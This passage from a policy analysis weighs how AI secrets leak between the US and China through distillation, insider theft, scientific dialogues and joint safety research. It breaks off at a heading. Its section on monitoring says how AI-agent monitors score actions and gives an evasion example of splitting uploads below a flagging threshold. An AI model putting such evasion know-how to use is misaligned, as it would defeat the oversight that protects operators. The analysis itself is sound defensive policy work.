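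The agencies' most ambitious claim, quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The published volumes of copied answers don't show whether this is true. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens of text, so a few billion from Claude or GPT would be a tiny share of that. But a good set of answers can have a large effect in later training, when a developer teaches the model to write software or follow instructions, because that stage uses much less data. To find out how much the copying mattered, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. Just Security, which makes the national security case against these campaigns, also treats how much capability was transferred as uncertain.

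Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so the student can pick up the teacher's way of breaking a programming task into steps, its habits in using tools, and its reasoning where the teacher displays it. The collector does not get the teacher's weights, its training data, the company's chip designs or the records of failed experiments, which all stay on the company's servers. The collector also needs a capable model of its own to train and can question only models that it can reach, so distillation reveals little about a system that a laboratory has not released. Ding's files, by contrast, described the machinery and contained none of a model's behavior.

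Copying answers is also harder to classify than copying files. Anthropic had sold access to Claude's answers, though not for this purpose or to users in China. Lichtenberg (2026) places the case in a longstanding argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. It is unclear what the government can do. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, welcomed the White House's "fist-shaking" but doubted that its plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

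### Suspicion of employees with ties to China

In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, sent identical letters to nine American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They were worried that employees with ties to China could gain access to the most advanced systems, and asked each company to answer nine questions by 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The senators asked how the companies vet staff and manage insider threats, whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they would notify the government of a threat, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

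These are reasonable questions to ask a company whose secrets may affect national security. Google's experience suggests that some of the answers would have been uncomfortable. The company had badge readers, activity logs, training courses and automatic limits on network access from China, but Ding still copied files for almost a year.

The emphasis on ties to China is the weak part. Relatives in China can expose an engineer to pressure, so such ties are relevant to security. But many loyal employees have them too, and screening for them misses anyone who sells secrets for money, as the American engineer William Bell did to a Polish officer. Ding's actions were stronger warning signs. He held an undeclared post at a Chinese company, moved confidential text to a private account and had a colleague scan his badge. A company that watches for such behavior can apply the same rules to everyone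 and would have had a better chance of catching him.

Treating origin as a warning sign also has drawbacks. AInauten's *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, a newsletter commentary, supports stricter vetting but warns that blanket suspicion amounts to discrimination and drives talented people back to China. Those who leave can legally take what they know with them. This objection is serious because people fear that the prosecutions of university scientists had the same effect, though nobody has measured the effect at AI companies.

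The government has used nationality more bluntly than the senators proposed. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department suspended access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. CyberScoop reported that five Democratic senators called this overstepping and warned that such erratic interventions could push customers toward Chinese models.

### The claims about Stanford

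Universities near the companies have faced similar suspicions. In May 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, claimed that China was running a broad intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford University, which trains many of Silicon Valley's AI researchers. It described a man calling himself Charles Chen who posed online as a Stanford student, befriended a student working on China, asked about her background and encouraged her to visit the country. Experts who advised her thought he probably worked for Chinese intelligence. The newspaper also wrote that Chinese students came under pressure to report on research, including the methods and know-how behind AI work.

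Most of the article's sources were anonymous, so outsiders could not check how much each had seen. Stanford said it was looking into the claims and had contacted federal law enforcement. Critics objected that the article cast suspicion on Chinese students in general.

Chen's approach is the most specific part of the story and looks like ordinary spotting and development, but his target studied China, not AI. The claim about AI know-how is plausible but less well supported, since the article did not identify a stolen method or a Chinese project that had benefited from one.

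### What collectors can get legally

Chinese developers can learn a great deal without stealing anything. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. Meta later released the weights of several of its Llama models, so anyone could download a complete model, study it and train it further. American developers can also learn from Chinese companies, which have released many models and described how they trained them.

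As the commercial stakes have grown, leading American companies have published less of what a competitor would most like to know, such as how they selected the training data. The people who did the work still remember it, so hiring them is the most valuable legal way to get this information. California, where most of these companies are based, refuses to enforce almost any agreement that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. In early 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hired a senior Google researcher to lead basic research on its models. Someone in that position may not bring files or disclose a former employer's trade secrets. But experienced researchers remember which approaches failed, and will steer a new team away from them without revealing anything specific.

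Collectors can also pick up secrets at conferences, though less reliably. Thousands of researchers attend the largest AI meetings, and many of them talk about unpublished work in the corridors, but a collector has to hope that the right person is there and says too much. The nuclear laboratories' experience with a careless analogy shows that this can happen, but there is very little public evidence of AI secrets being lost in conversation.

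| Route | What it yields | Cost to the collector | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who copies files | Detailed designs and code; possibly weights | Finding someone with access and a motive; the employee risks prison | Strong for Ding's theft; weak for delivery to anyone in China |
| Hacking | Internal discussions, files; possibly weights | Skilled attackers and time | One reported intrusion at OpenAI, with no known state link |
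| Distillation | The behavior of released models | Accounts, proxies, fees and a capable model to train | Strong for its scale; weak for how much it helped |
| Papers and open weights | Published methods and complete models | Almost nothing | Beyond dispute, because everything is public |
| Hiring | Know-how, including what failed | A competitive salary | Strong that people move; weak for what they pass on |
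| Conference talk | Hints about methods and progress; personal contacts | Travel and patience | Weak for AI; better for nuclear weapons and radar |

### What this implies for safety dialogues

Defenders of the exchanges are right that most of the material leaked by other routes. No workshop could produce 14,000 pages of engineering documents or 16 million answers from Claude, and a ban on dialogues would have stopped neither. The defenders conclude that an intelligence service with all these routes has no need of a safety dialogue. But someone at a dinner might mention both what an American laboratory plans to release next year, which distillation does not reveal, and its failures, most of which papers leave out. A collector who already has the papers and the model's answers may also learn more from such a remark than one who starts with nothing.

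Critics see a risk in dialogues because copying files and hiring both depend on finding the right person, and a dialogue gives an intelligence service a chance to spot one. The Ding case gives this argument only limited support. The recorded approach to him was a job offer by email, and a recruiter can find thousands of other engineers through author lists and professional networking sites. A dialogue would be more useful for reaching someone who ignores strangers' messages but answers a respected colleague. Even then, an introduction is of little use unless that person has access to secrets or is likely to gain it. An engineer with access to a company's code who attends one dinner may therefore be a more useful contact than a philosopher without access who attends five dialogues.

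## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI scientists

Most unofficial dialogues bring together professors, former officials and think tank staff, few of whom know an AI company's secrets. The 2023 Geneva meetings were different because employees of leading AI companies attended.

### The Geneva meetings

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions sent representatives, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which retells a report in the *Financial Times*. The Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Shaikh Group,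 which mainly mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, led the talks.

Western companies risked more in these dialogues than their Chinese competitors did, and could learn less about those competitors in return. An OpenAI researcher could let slip something about OpenAI, but a Tsinghua professor probably knew little about ByteDance's unpublished work.

The participants discussed the risks of AI, investment in safety research, and policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and the British summit of November 2023. They told the *Financial Times* that they ultimately aimed to find a scientific way to develop more sophisticated AI safely. Because that aim is so broad, it is hard to say in advance which technical subjects are off limits.

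According to one participant, the organizers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. The public learned of the talks only in January 2024, from the newspaper. Neither account mentions a confidentiality rule, a joint statement or a security briefing like the ones American weapons scientists received before meeting Chinese colleagues in the 1990s.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

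The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much more public. Four senior scientists convened the first one in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the four wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments. FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, ran the event with Russell's research center and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the event, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has continued the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

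| Meeting | Place | Main subject of the public statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Oxford | Global action on AI safety |
| March 2024 | Beijing | "Red lines" that AI development should not cross |
| September 2024 | Venice | AI safety as a global public good |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend |
| April 2026 | London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

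Computer scientists including Geoffrey Hinton spent three days in Venice working with governance experts on how to enforce the red lines from the Beijing meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and support research on independent verification, which would let one country check another's claims about its AI systems.

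The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the meeting's full statement. The participants expected that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted developers to test models before release and to delay those that cross agreed danger thresholds, under a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. They also called on countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks and require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

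The London statement gives the group's forecast but does not name any company or model, or identify whose experience shaped the forecast. Participants may have learned more during the three days of discussion. Tsinghua AIR does not mention any rule about what participants may repeat afterwards.

The Chinese government could easily have known about the dialogues. The Beijing Academy of AI was a partner in the 2024 meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide for organizers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), describes the academy as a quasi-government body that was also developing some of the most advanced models. The guide adds that organizers could not hide participants' identities from governments and should not try.

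Two of the five meetings took place in China. A clean device matters more there than in Venice, because the Chinese state has more opportunity to tamper with a visitor's phone or laptop.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have run a track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, American participants who have both worked in the US government, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman had just appeared on stage at a UN conference with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian.

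The dialogue is mainly about preventing AI from contributing to an accidental conflict and keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Edelman said it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither he nor Hass described a confidentiality rule, but Edelman said governments have "total deniability", meaning they can adopt an idea from the talks or disown it.

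The participants want both governments to hear what they discuss, so reporting to Beijing is part of the purpose, not a breach. Washington also benefits from such reports. Edelman got the impression that Chinese officials, like American ones, think AI is moving faster than government can follow, and that the Chinese side is worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism.

Former officials are unlikely to know how a company trains its next model, but they may know how American officials think about AI and whom to call in Washington, knowledge that an intelligence recruiter would also value.

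### No public case of a leak

None of the agency warnings, prosecutions or congressional letters discussed so far attributes a lost AI secret to one of these dialogues. The clearest breach of confidence came when several people told a newspaper about the Geneva meetings, within about six months of the first one. That disclosure did not reveal any company's technical secrets.

The lack of public cases is especially weak evidence that sensitive information doesn't leak in these dialogues, because a conversation over dinner leaves no record like the network history that exposed Linwei Ding. A speaker who reveals too much may not notice, or may prefer not to report it.

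The lack of publicly known leaks is weak evidence that these meetings don't leak secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 20 closed meetings and that one leak in ten eventually becomes public. If each meeting has a 2 percent chance of leaking a secret, there is a 96 percent chance that the public has heard of no leak. If each has a 10 percent chance, the chance that the public has heard of none is still 82 percent.

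### The argument that dialogues add little

Guest, Aird and Heide accept that a dialogue could spread know-how for building more powerful AI. They think this could speed up progress before safety work is ready and increase the number of actors able to build dangerous systems. This risk could also make companies reluctant to send anyone. But they expect the dialogues to make little difference beyond what would happen anyway.

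They reason that researchers who are happy to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. Those who think they should keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too, and will probably be especially careful when Chinese scientists are present.

They still recommend that organizers set clear rules against sharing technical specifics that would speed up AI development, invite people who are likely to follow them, and keep to conceptual questions where possible. Organizers could also leave out researchers who are building the most advanced systems if a dialogue doesn't particularly need them. The guide acknowledges that detailed safety discussions are hard to separate from technical specifics, and that some areas of safety research are much more sensitive than others.

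Heide is not a neutral judge, since he helped develop IDAIS and co-founded the organization that runs it. The argument is still good, but it only explains why a dialogue is an inefficient way to obtain a method that its owner would publish anyway.

Guest and colleagues mention one exception, an insight that a researcher is willing to discuss but has not yet put in a paper. Such insights have probably become more common since 2023, because leading companies now publish less about their methods.

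A larger gap is that people also disclose things unintentionally. The American weapons scientist, for example, did not want to share the secret but revealed it by offering Chinese colleagues an analogy.

### Progress, recruitment and trust

The safeguards work best for algorithmic secrets. A rule against technical specifics should stop a participant from explaining a new training method. It does much less to protect information about progress, because a question such as "How soon will models be able to run a cyberattack alone?" is conceptual, and an insider's answer may draw on knowledge of an unreleased model. Even a refusal to answer can be informative if the same person answered similar questions freely the year before.

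Some suggested topics make this harder. Guest and colleagues propose discussing red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, and they hope dialogues will make such measures more concrete. The more detail an insider gives about a company's tests, the greater the risk of the inference Guest and Williams warned about.

The rule on technical specifics does not prevent recruitment either, since an intelligence officer can assess someone who says nothing secret. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to invite people with good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence, but those connections also make a participant attractive to a recruiter. Leaving out researchers who build the most advanced systems is therefore the most useful safeguard, because it reduces both what participants can reveal and what they could later steal. This protection is incomplete, since a doctoral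 student who attends may join an AI company two years later.

Much of the guide's other advice is about building trust. It draws partly on the Pugwash Conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear arms control from 1957 and contributed to treaties limiting nuclear tests and missile defenses. Several things that help participants trust each other would also help someone trying to extract information from them:

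| Advice to organizers | How it helps the dialogue | How it could help a collector |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange shared meals and excursions | People form friendships across the political divide | Private conversations away from the workplace |
| Include technical discussions | Scientists work together on questions with clear answers | Experts correct one another's mistakes |
| Invite some of the same people again | Relationships become stronger | More time to develop a prospect |
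| Keep some names from the public | Participants avoid political attacks | Fewer outsiders can notice a suspicious follow-up |
| Do not reveal who said what | Participants speak more freely | Security officers may not learn who asked a leading question |

The last row describes the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not identify the speaker. The rule protects the speaker's reputation but not the information, which any participant can pass to a government without breaking the rule. It could also prevent the kind of debriefing that gave the American weapons laboratories a chance to notice a pattern in their hosts' questions. Organizers could fix this by letting participants tell their employers about suspicious approaches and name the people who made them.

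Organizers can reconcile the two kinds of advice more easily if they are clear about what kind of trust they need. A Chinese and an American scientist may each need to believe that the other is sincerely worried about AI and will report the discussion honestly at home, but neither needs to hear about an unreleased model to believe this. The Brookings dialogue has lasted seven years although the two governments do not trust each other, which suggests that a track II dialogue can work with fairly limited trust, at least on policy questions.

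### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for the marginal effect to be small. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose an American company has a secret that keeps it six months ahead of a Chinese rival. A meeting has a 2 percent chance of revealing the secret. There is a 70 percent chance that it leaks by another route, so the meeting makes a difference only in the remaining 30 percent of cases. The expected loss of lead from the meeting is 6 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.036 months, or about one day.

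If the meeting also has a 1 percent chance of leading to the recruitment of an insider who later exposes five such secrets, the expected loss from recruitment is 5 × 6 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.09 months, or about three days. In this example, that is more than twice the expected loss from careless talk, even though recruitment is half as likely.

The two losses add up to about four days per meeting. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

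| Assumption changed | Expected loss per meeting |
|---|---|
| None | About 4 days |
| 95 percent chance that the secrets leak anyway | About 15 hours |
| 10 percent chance that the secrets leak anyway | 11 to 12 days |
| 10 percent chance that talk reveals the secret | About 8 days |
| 0.1 percent chance of an insider | A little over 1 day |
| 5 percent chance of an insider | About 15 days |
| The insider exposes 20 secrets | About 12 days |

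The chance of gaining an insider is the least certain of these numbers, and the result depends heavily on it. The expected harm from recruitment exceeds that from talk whenever the chance is above 0.4 percent, and no public evidence shows whether it is. The estimate should also include only the risk that the meeting adds, which is zero if a recruiter would have found the same engineer through a professional networking site.

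Another problem with the 70 percent figure is that it counts the early loss of a secret as harmless if the secret would have leaked later anyway. If those secrets would otherwise have taken three months to leak, the meeting shortens the lead by three months in each of those cases, and the total loss roughly doubles to about eight days. Defenders of the dialogues who point out that everything leaks eventually therefore need to estimate how long the leaks would take.

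Other simplifications make the loss look too large. Five secrets worth six months each may overlap, so the total loss from all five might be much less than 30 months. If every participant is an academic who knows no company secrets, both percentages are close to zero. The example fits a meeting like Geneva much better than one like Brookings-Tsinghua.

An average of four days is also misleading for any single meeting, because nearly all meetings would cause no loss and a few would cause a loss of months. A company that sends an employee accepts a small chance of a serious loss, and it can reduce that chance considerably by sending a policy employee who has no access to model code.

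### Bernie Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, hosted a discussion of AI at the US Capitol. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal spoke alongside Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who joined by video from China. The event lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

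The speakers avoided company secrets. Zeng described a set of safety tests from the Beijing institute that covers 94 kinds of threat. Xue explained how China regulates AI and argued that it is inaccurate to describe the two countries as being in a race, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Xue wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" for cooperation, including joint work on safety standards and protocols.

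Criticism of Sanders's AI panel began before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent thought the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Rick Crawford, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a national security threat, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*.

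Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was more measured. He respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought them overstated, and he objected to discussing them in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, which quotes him, notes that Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has ties to it.

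Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could do the same. He added that competition with China did not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a good answer to anyone who opposes any discussion of AI between Americans and Chinese experts, but a weaker one to Bessent, whose complaint was about who gets to shape the rules.

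Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that a dialogue could harm its participants if outsiders saw them as dealing with an adversary. The Johnson administration avoided the Pugwash scientists in the 1960s because it feared being attacked on these grounds. This harm can occur without espionage, and it may fall hardest on participants in public events, who are easiest to identify.

### Influence and espionage

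Among the panel's critics, Bessent and Sobolik mainly feared that people with ties to the Chinese government would influence American policy. Senator Dave McCormick instead cited China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft when he called the event "crazy", according to Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*.

McCormick's objection has little force against this event, because the speakers in Washington were academics addressing a public livestream that anyone, including Chinese intelligence, could watch. Particle News noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Contacts made through the panel could in theory lead to recruitment later, but Xue and Zeng were in China and had no private dinner with the other guests.

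The fear of influence fits the panel better. Xue may sincerely believe that there is no race between the two countries, but Beijing would also benefit if Americans believed it and relaxed. Viewers could take that into account if they knew about Xue's official role. Sanders mentioned only the two guests' institutions in his opening thanks, although Xue later referred to the committee while describing Chinese policy. A fuller introduction would have been an easy way to address part of the objection.

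In a letter dated 21 July 2026, which deals only with influence, Rep. Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups were secretly shaping the debate over AI (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They cited Chinese and Russian state media that oppose new American data centers and export controls, and nonprofits with alleged foreign funding. They also asked whether any of these groups should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it.

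The letter does not mention scientific dialogues or lost secrets. It relies heavily on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The members acknowledge that many Americans are worried about AI's expansion, and the fact that state media agree with those Americans does not show that Beijing persuaded them. Evidence of undisclosed payments would be much stronger, and the investigation the members requested is a reasonable way to look for it.

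The fears of hidden influence and lost secrets call for different precautions. Organizers can counter hidden influence by publishing who attended, who paid and which official posts the speakers hold. To protect secrets, they need to limit who attends and what participants say. A public panel is therefore well protected against espionage but gives foreign experts a large audience. A closed dialogue limits that audience but gives participants more opportunity to reveal secrets.

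Open statements also let outsiders check for bias. The London proposal from IDAIS to delay dangerous models could slow Chinese companies as well as American ones, which weakens any suspicion that it reflects Chinese influence. The participants addressed it to both countries and called delays particularly important for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after release. Chinese companies have released many such models.

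Sanders has since suggested going further than a public discussion. On 11 May, before Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing, he urged the two leaders to let top scientists "share technical information" and develop red lines for dangerous AI behavior, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. McCormick's fear could apply much more strongly to that proposal than to the panel, depending on what information the scientists shared.

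## What joint technical safety research would reveal

If American and Chinese scientists shared technical information about AI, as Sanders proposed, somebody would have to decide what was safe to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to work this out for four areas of safety research. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations.

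Some of these researchers have a stake in the answer. Siddiqui and Conor McGurk work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, and Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, helped convene the first meeting. But they name specific ways cooperation could go wrong, which a skeptic can check one at a time.

Joint research is more common than the political dispute suggests. By one count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since, although Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign partners.

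### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival:

- The research could advance the global frontier, making the most powerful AI systems more powerful still.
- It could help the rival more than the country in the lead, through either the results or the access that the project requires.
- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-run cyberattacks would do to a country's networks, for instance, need to know where those networks are weak.
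- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way around a system's normal controls.

They leave out recruitment, which depends more on who takes part than on the subject. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Area | Advancing the global frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely, because most only confirm a claim; mathematical proofs about a model could reveal new properties | Low if the parties agree beforehand what to check | Possible: chip designs, data-center equipment and security | A backdoor could let a partner fake compliance |
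| Protocols | Low, because they record existing practice | Minimal where both sides already have the knowledge | Low, unless they are very detailed or concern national security | No access to AI systems, but countries can bend standards in their own favor |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools also serve other research; probably a small addition | Possible, but partners might notice misuse of a shared system | Possible if it builds on national facilities; low for general testing software | Misuse of computing power; backdoors |
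| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers compete for a high score | Possible: some testing methods also improve performance, and a test can guide someone building a dangerous ability | High for cyberattack tests; low for tests of false or biased answers | Low for shared questions; higher if partners get access to models and servers |

Joint work on verification would reveal fairly little, because a verifier only checks a claim that somebody has already made. For example, a verifier who receives a model and a set of data only confirms or denies that the developer used that data, while an evaluator might try to find out which data the developer used. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia both joined and later left. Its members let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution,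 so everyone knows in advance how much a flight can reveal.

Protocols are agreed procedures that specify, for example, when a developer should report an incident or which test result should delay a release. Writing one mostly means organizing what all the parties already know, and doesn't require access to anyone else's model. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have long pushed for international standards that suit their own industries.

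Verification can still expose a lot about hardware and buildings. Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than 20 million chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 83 days, so an inspector needs a reliable chip count and a record of how long each chip ran. An inspector who counts the chips in person will also see the network equipment, the cameras and the locks. The chips could produce a signed record of their own use instead, but the engineers who design that function together may need to know in detail how the chips work. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that would work with any chip, which could avoid part of this problem.

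A partner who helps design such a mechanism could also hide a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the mechanism openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. This should work better for software than for chips, which are much harder to inspect.

The reasoning about infrastructure is weaker. The claim is that partners who share computing facilities would more easily notice if one of them was approaching a decisive capability there. But a partner who wanted to hide this could copy the shared software and do the sensitive work at home.

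The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement, and they cover areas too broad for a scientist to use in deciding what to say at a workshop. For example, a test for biased answers would reveal much less than a verification device built into an unreleased chip, even though evaluations as a whole look riskier than verification.

### Published methods and unpublished details

The main idea behind a safety technique is usually public. A company's advantage tends to lie in the details it has learned by using the technique on its own models.

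Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version, the model's estimated probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. A two-point lead gives about 88 percent. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

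OpenAI published all of this in 2022, so a visitor from Beijing would gain nothing from hearing the method explained again. The published results also showed the method's commercial value, because people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of a model with 175 billion weights that was not.

The company's instructions to the people who compare answers, the mix of coding problems and ordinary conversation, the size of the penalty and the record of failed attempts are more sensitive. An engineer who said, "We stopped improving after the second round until we replaced half the human ratings with automatic checks," could save another team weeks of failed runs. The remark would also be natural at a safety workshop, because safety researchers study how models exploit faulty rewards.

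RAND objects to sharing this technique for a different reason. The technique can instill any values, so the same training that makes a model respect freedom and equality can also make it follow Communist Party ideology.

Interpretability research is harder to divide this way. Researchers often train a second network to separate a model's internal activity into a large number of patterns, many of which correspond to something recognizable, such as a city or a programming error. They strengthen or suppress one pattern and observe how the model's answers change. The method is public, and American and Chinese teams can use it together on an open-weight model without revealing anything about a closed one. A company's findings about its own unreleased model are much more sensitive, particularly if they explain why a training run went wrong.

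Interpretability discoveries have apparently helped AI systems work with longer texts. In a few cases, according to RAND, they have also inspired designs that make AI systems more efficient but no safer. Such designs are most useful to developers who lack computing power, including Chinese companies under US chip controls. Nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will lead to such designs, so a rule that bans sharing capability-enhancing findings is hard to apply before the research is done.

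Monitoring carries a different risk. The monitor is often a second model that reads an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and gives each action a suspicion score. A person reviews any action that scores above a threshold. This basic design is public too. The threshold, the exact warning signs and the attacks the monitor has missed are usually secret. Revealing them would help someone evade the monitor, though it would do little to help a rival build a stronger model. For example, if a company's system flags only uploads larger than 50 megabytes, a thief who knew this limit could send 40 megabytes at a time. The signals a company uses to find accounts distilling its models are sensitive for the same reason.

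A monitor's logs can reveal more than its rules do, because the logs show what work a company gives its agents and how often the agents fail. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating to test monitors carries less risk than cooperating to test models directly. That seems right if the partners build a monitor for the purpose, but not if they test the one a company uses to protect its servers.

### Sharing parts of a cyberattack test

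Some parts of a test for dangerous capabilities are much more sensitive than others. Suppose an American company has written 200 tasks in which a model must break into simulated computer networks. Its unreleased model completes 60 of them from a simple prompt, and 130 with an unpublished method that lets it keep notes, try several approaches and check its own work. The company would like to work with a university in Shanghai to improve the test.

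| Part of the test | What it would disclose | What the company could share |
|---|---|---|
| Question types, such as finding a flaw in a web server | Which attacks the company considers worth testing | Any type that already appears in public tests |
| The 200 tasks and their automatic graders | Material for training a model to attack, and perhaps real flaws in software | A few harmless samples |
| The method that raised the result from 60 to 130 | A way to get more out of other models too | Nothing, unless it is already public |
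| The unreleased model's scores | How far the company has got and, over time, how fast it is moving | Nothing before release; probably the scores afterwards |

The tasks are sensitive because, as RAND warns, a developer could use such a test to train the ability it measures. A task with an automatic grader gives a model something to attempt and a signal of success, which is most of what reinforcement learning needs. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the steps from its successful attempts more likely. Training on the tasks also makes the test less useful, because a high score may reflect practice on those particular tasks.

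"Elicitation", the method in the third row, means getting the best performance a model is capable of, so that a test doesn't underestimate the danger. It is unrelated to the conversational technique spies use, which has the same name. Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive because a rival may be able to apply them directly to its own models.

In a 2022 experiment, adding a version of the instruction "think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 percent. That instruction is now common knowledge, but a researcher could easily pass on an unpublished trick of the same length in conversation.

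Scores reveal a model's progress but not the methods behind it. If the company reports that its model completed 80 tasks in June and 130 in September, its partner can estimate when the model will complete nearly all of them. Reporting only whether the model has crossed an agreed danger threshold reveals less, but when the answer changes from no to yes, the partner still learns roughly how capable the model is.

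The company and the university could also run the test without exchanging secrets. One would put the tasks on a sealed computer, the other would connect a model to it, and both would see only an agreed summary. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that testing environments can keep test data private. But someone still has to run the computer, and joint testing can give partners privileged access to models and equipment that they could compromise.

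### RAND's case for nontechnical topics

RAND thought it safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. In January 2025 it proposed that Americans and Chinese instead discuss red lines, frameworks for managing risk, how to set up and run a safety institute, and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific precaution if a model shows a specific ability.

The United States might learn more from nontechnical subjects, such as incident reporting, than from technical ones, where RAND thought the United States was clearly ahead. All three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still debating how such a system should work.

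RAND also worries that safety features from successful cooperation could encourage China to use AI in more dangerous settings, just as seatbelts and brakes might encourage someone to drive faster. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. If a safety method halves the rate of accidents per use, but China uses AI three times as often, the number of accidents rises by half. This is possible, but RAND doesn't estimate either effect for AI. The argument also applies to safety improvements that Chinese scientists make on their own, and RAND concedes that some nontechnical cooperation could have the same result.

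RAND partly accepts the argument that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same secrets anyway. It responds that even a few months' technical lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. That is a good reason to protect an unpublished training method, but a weak one to avoid joint work on published methods and open-weight models.

### The Singapore Consensus

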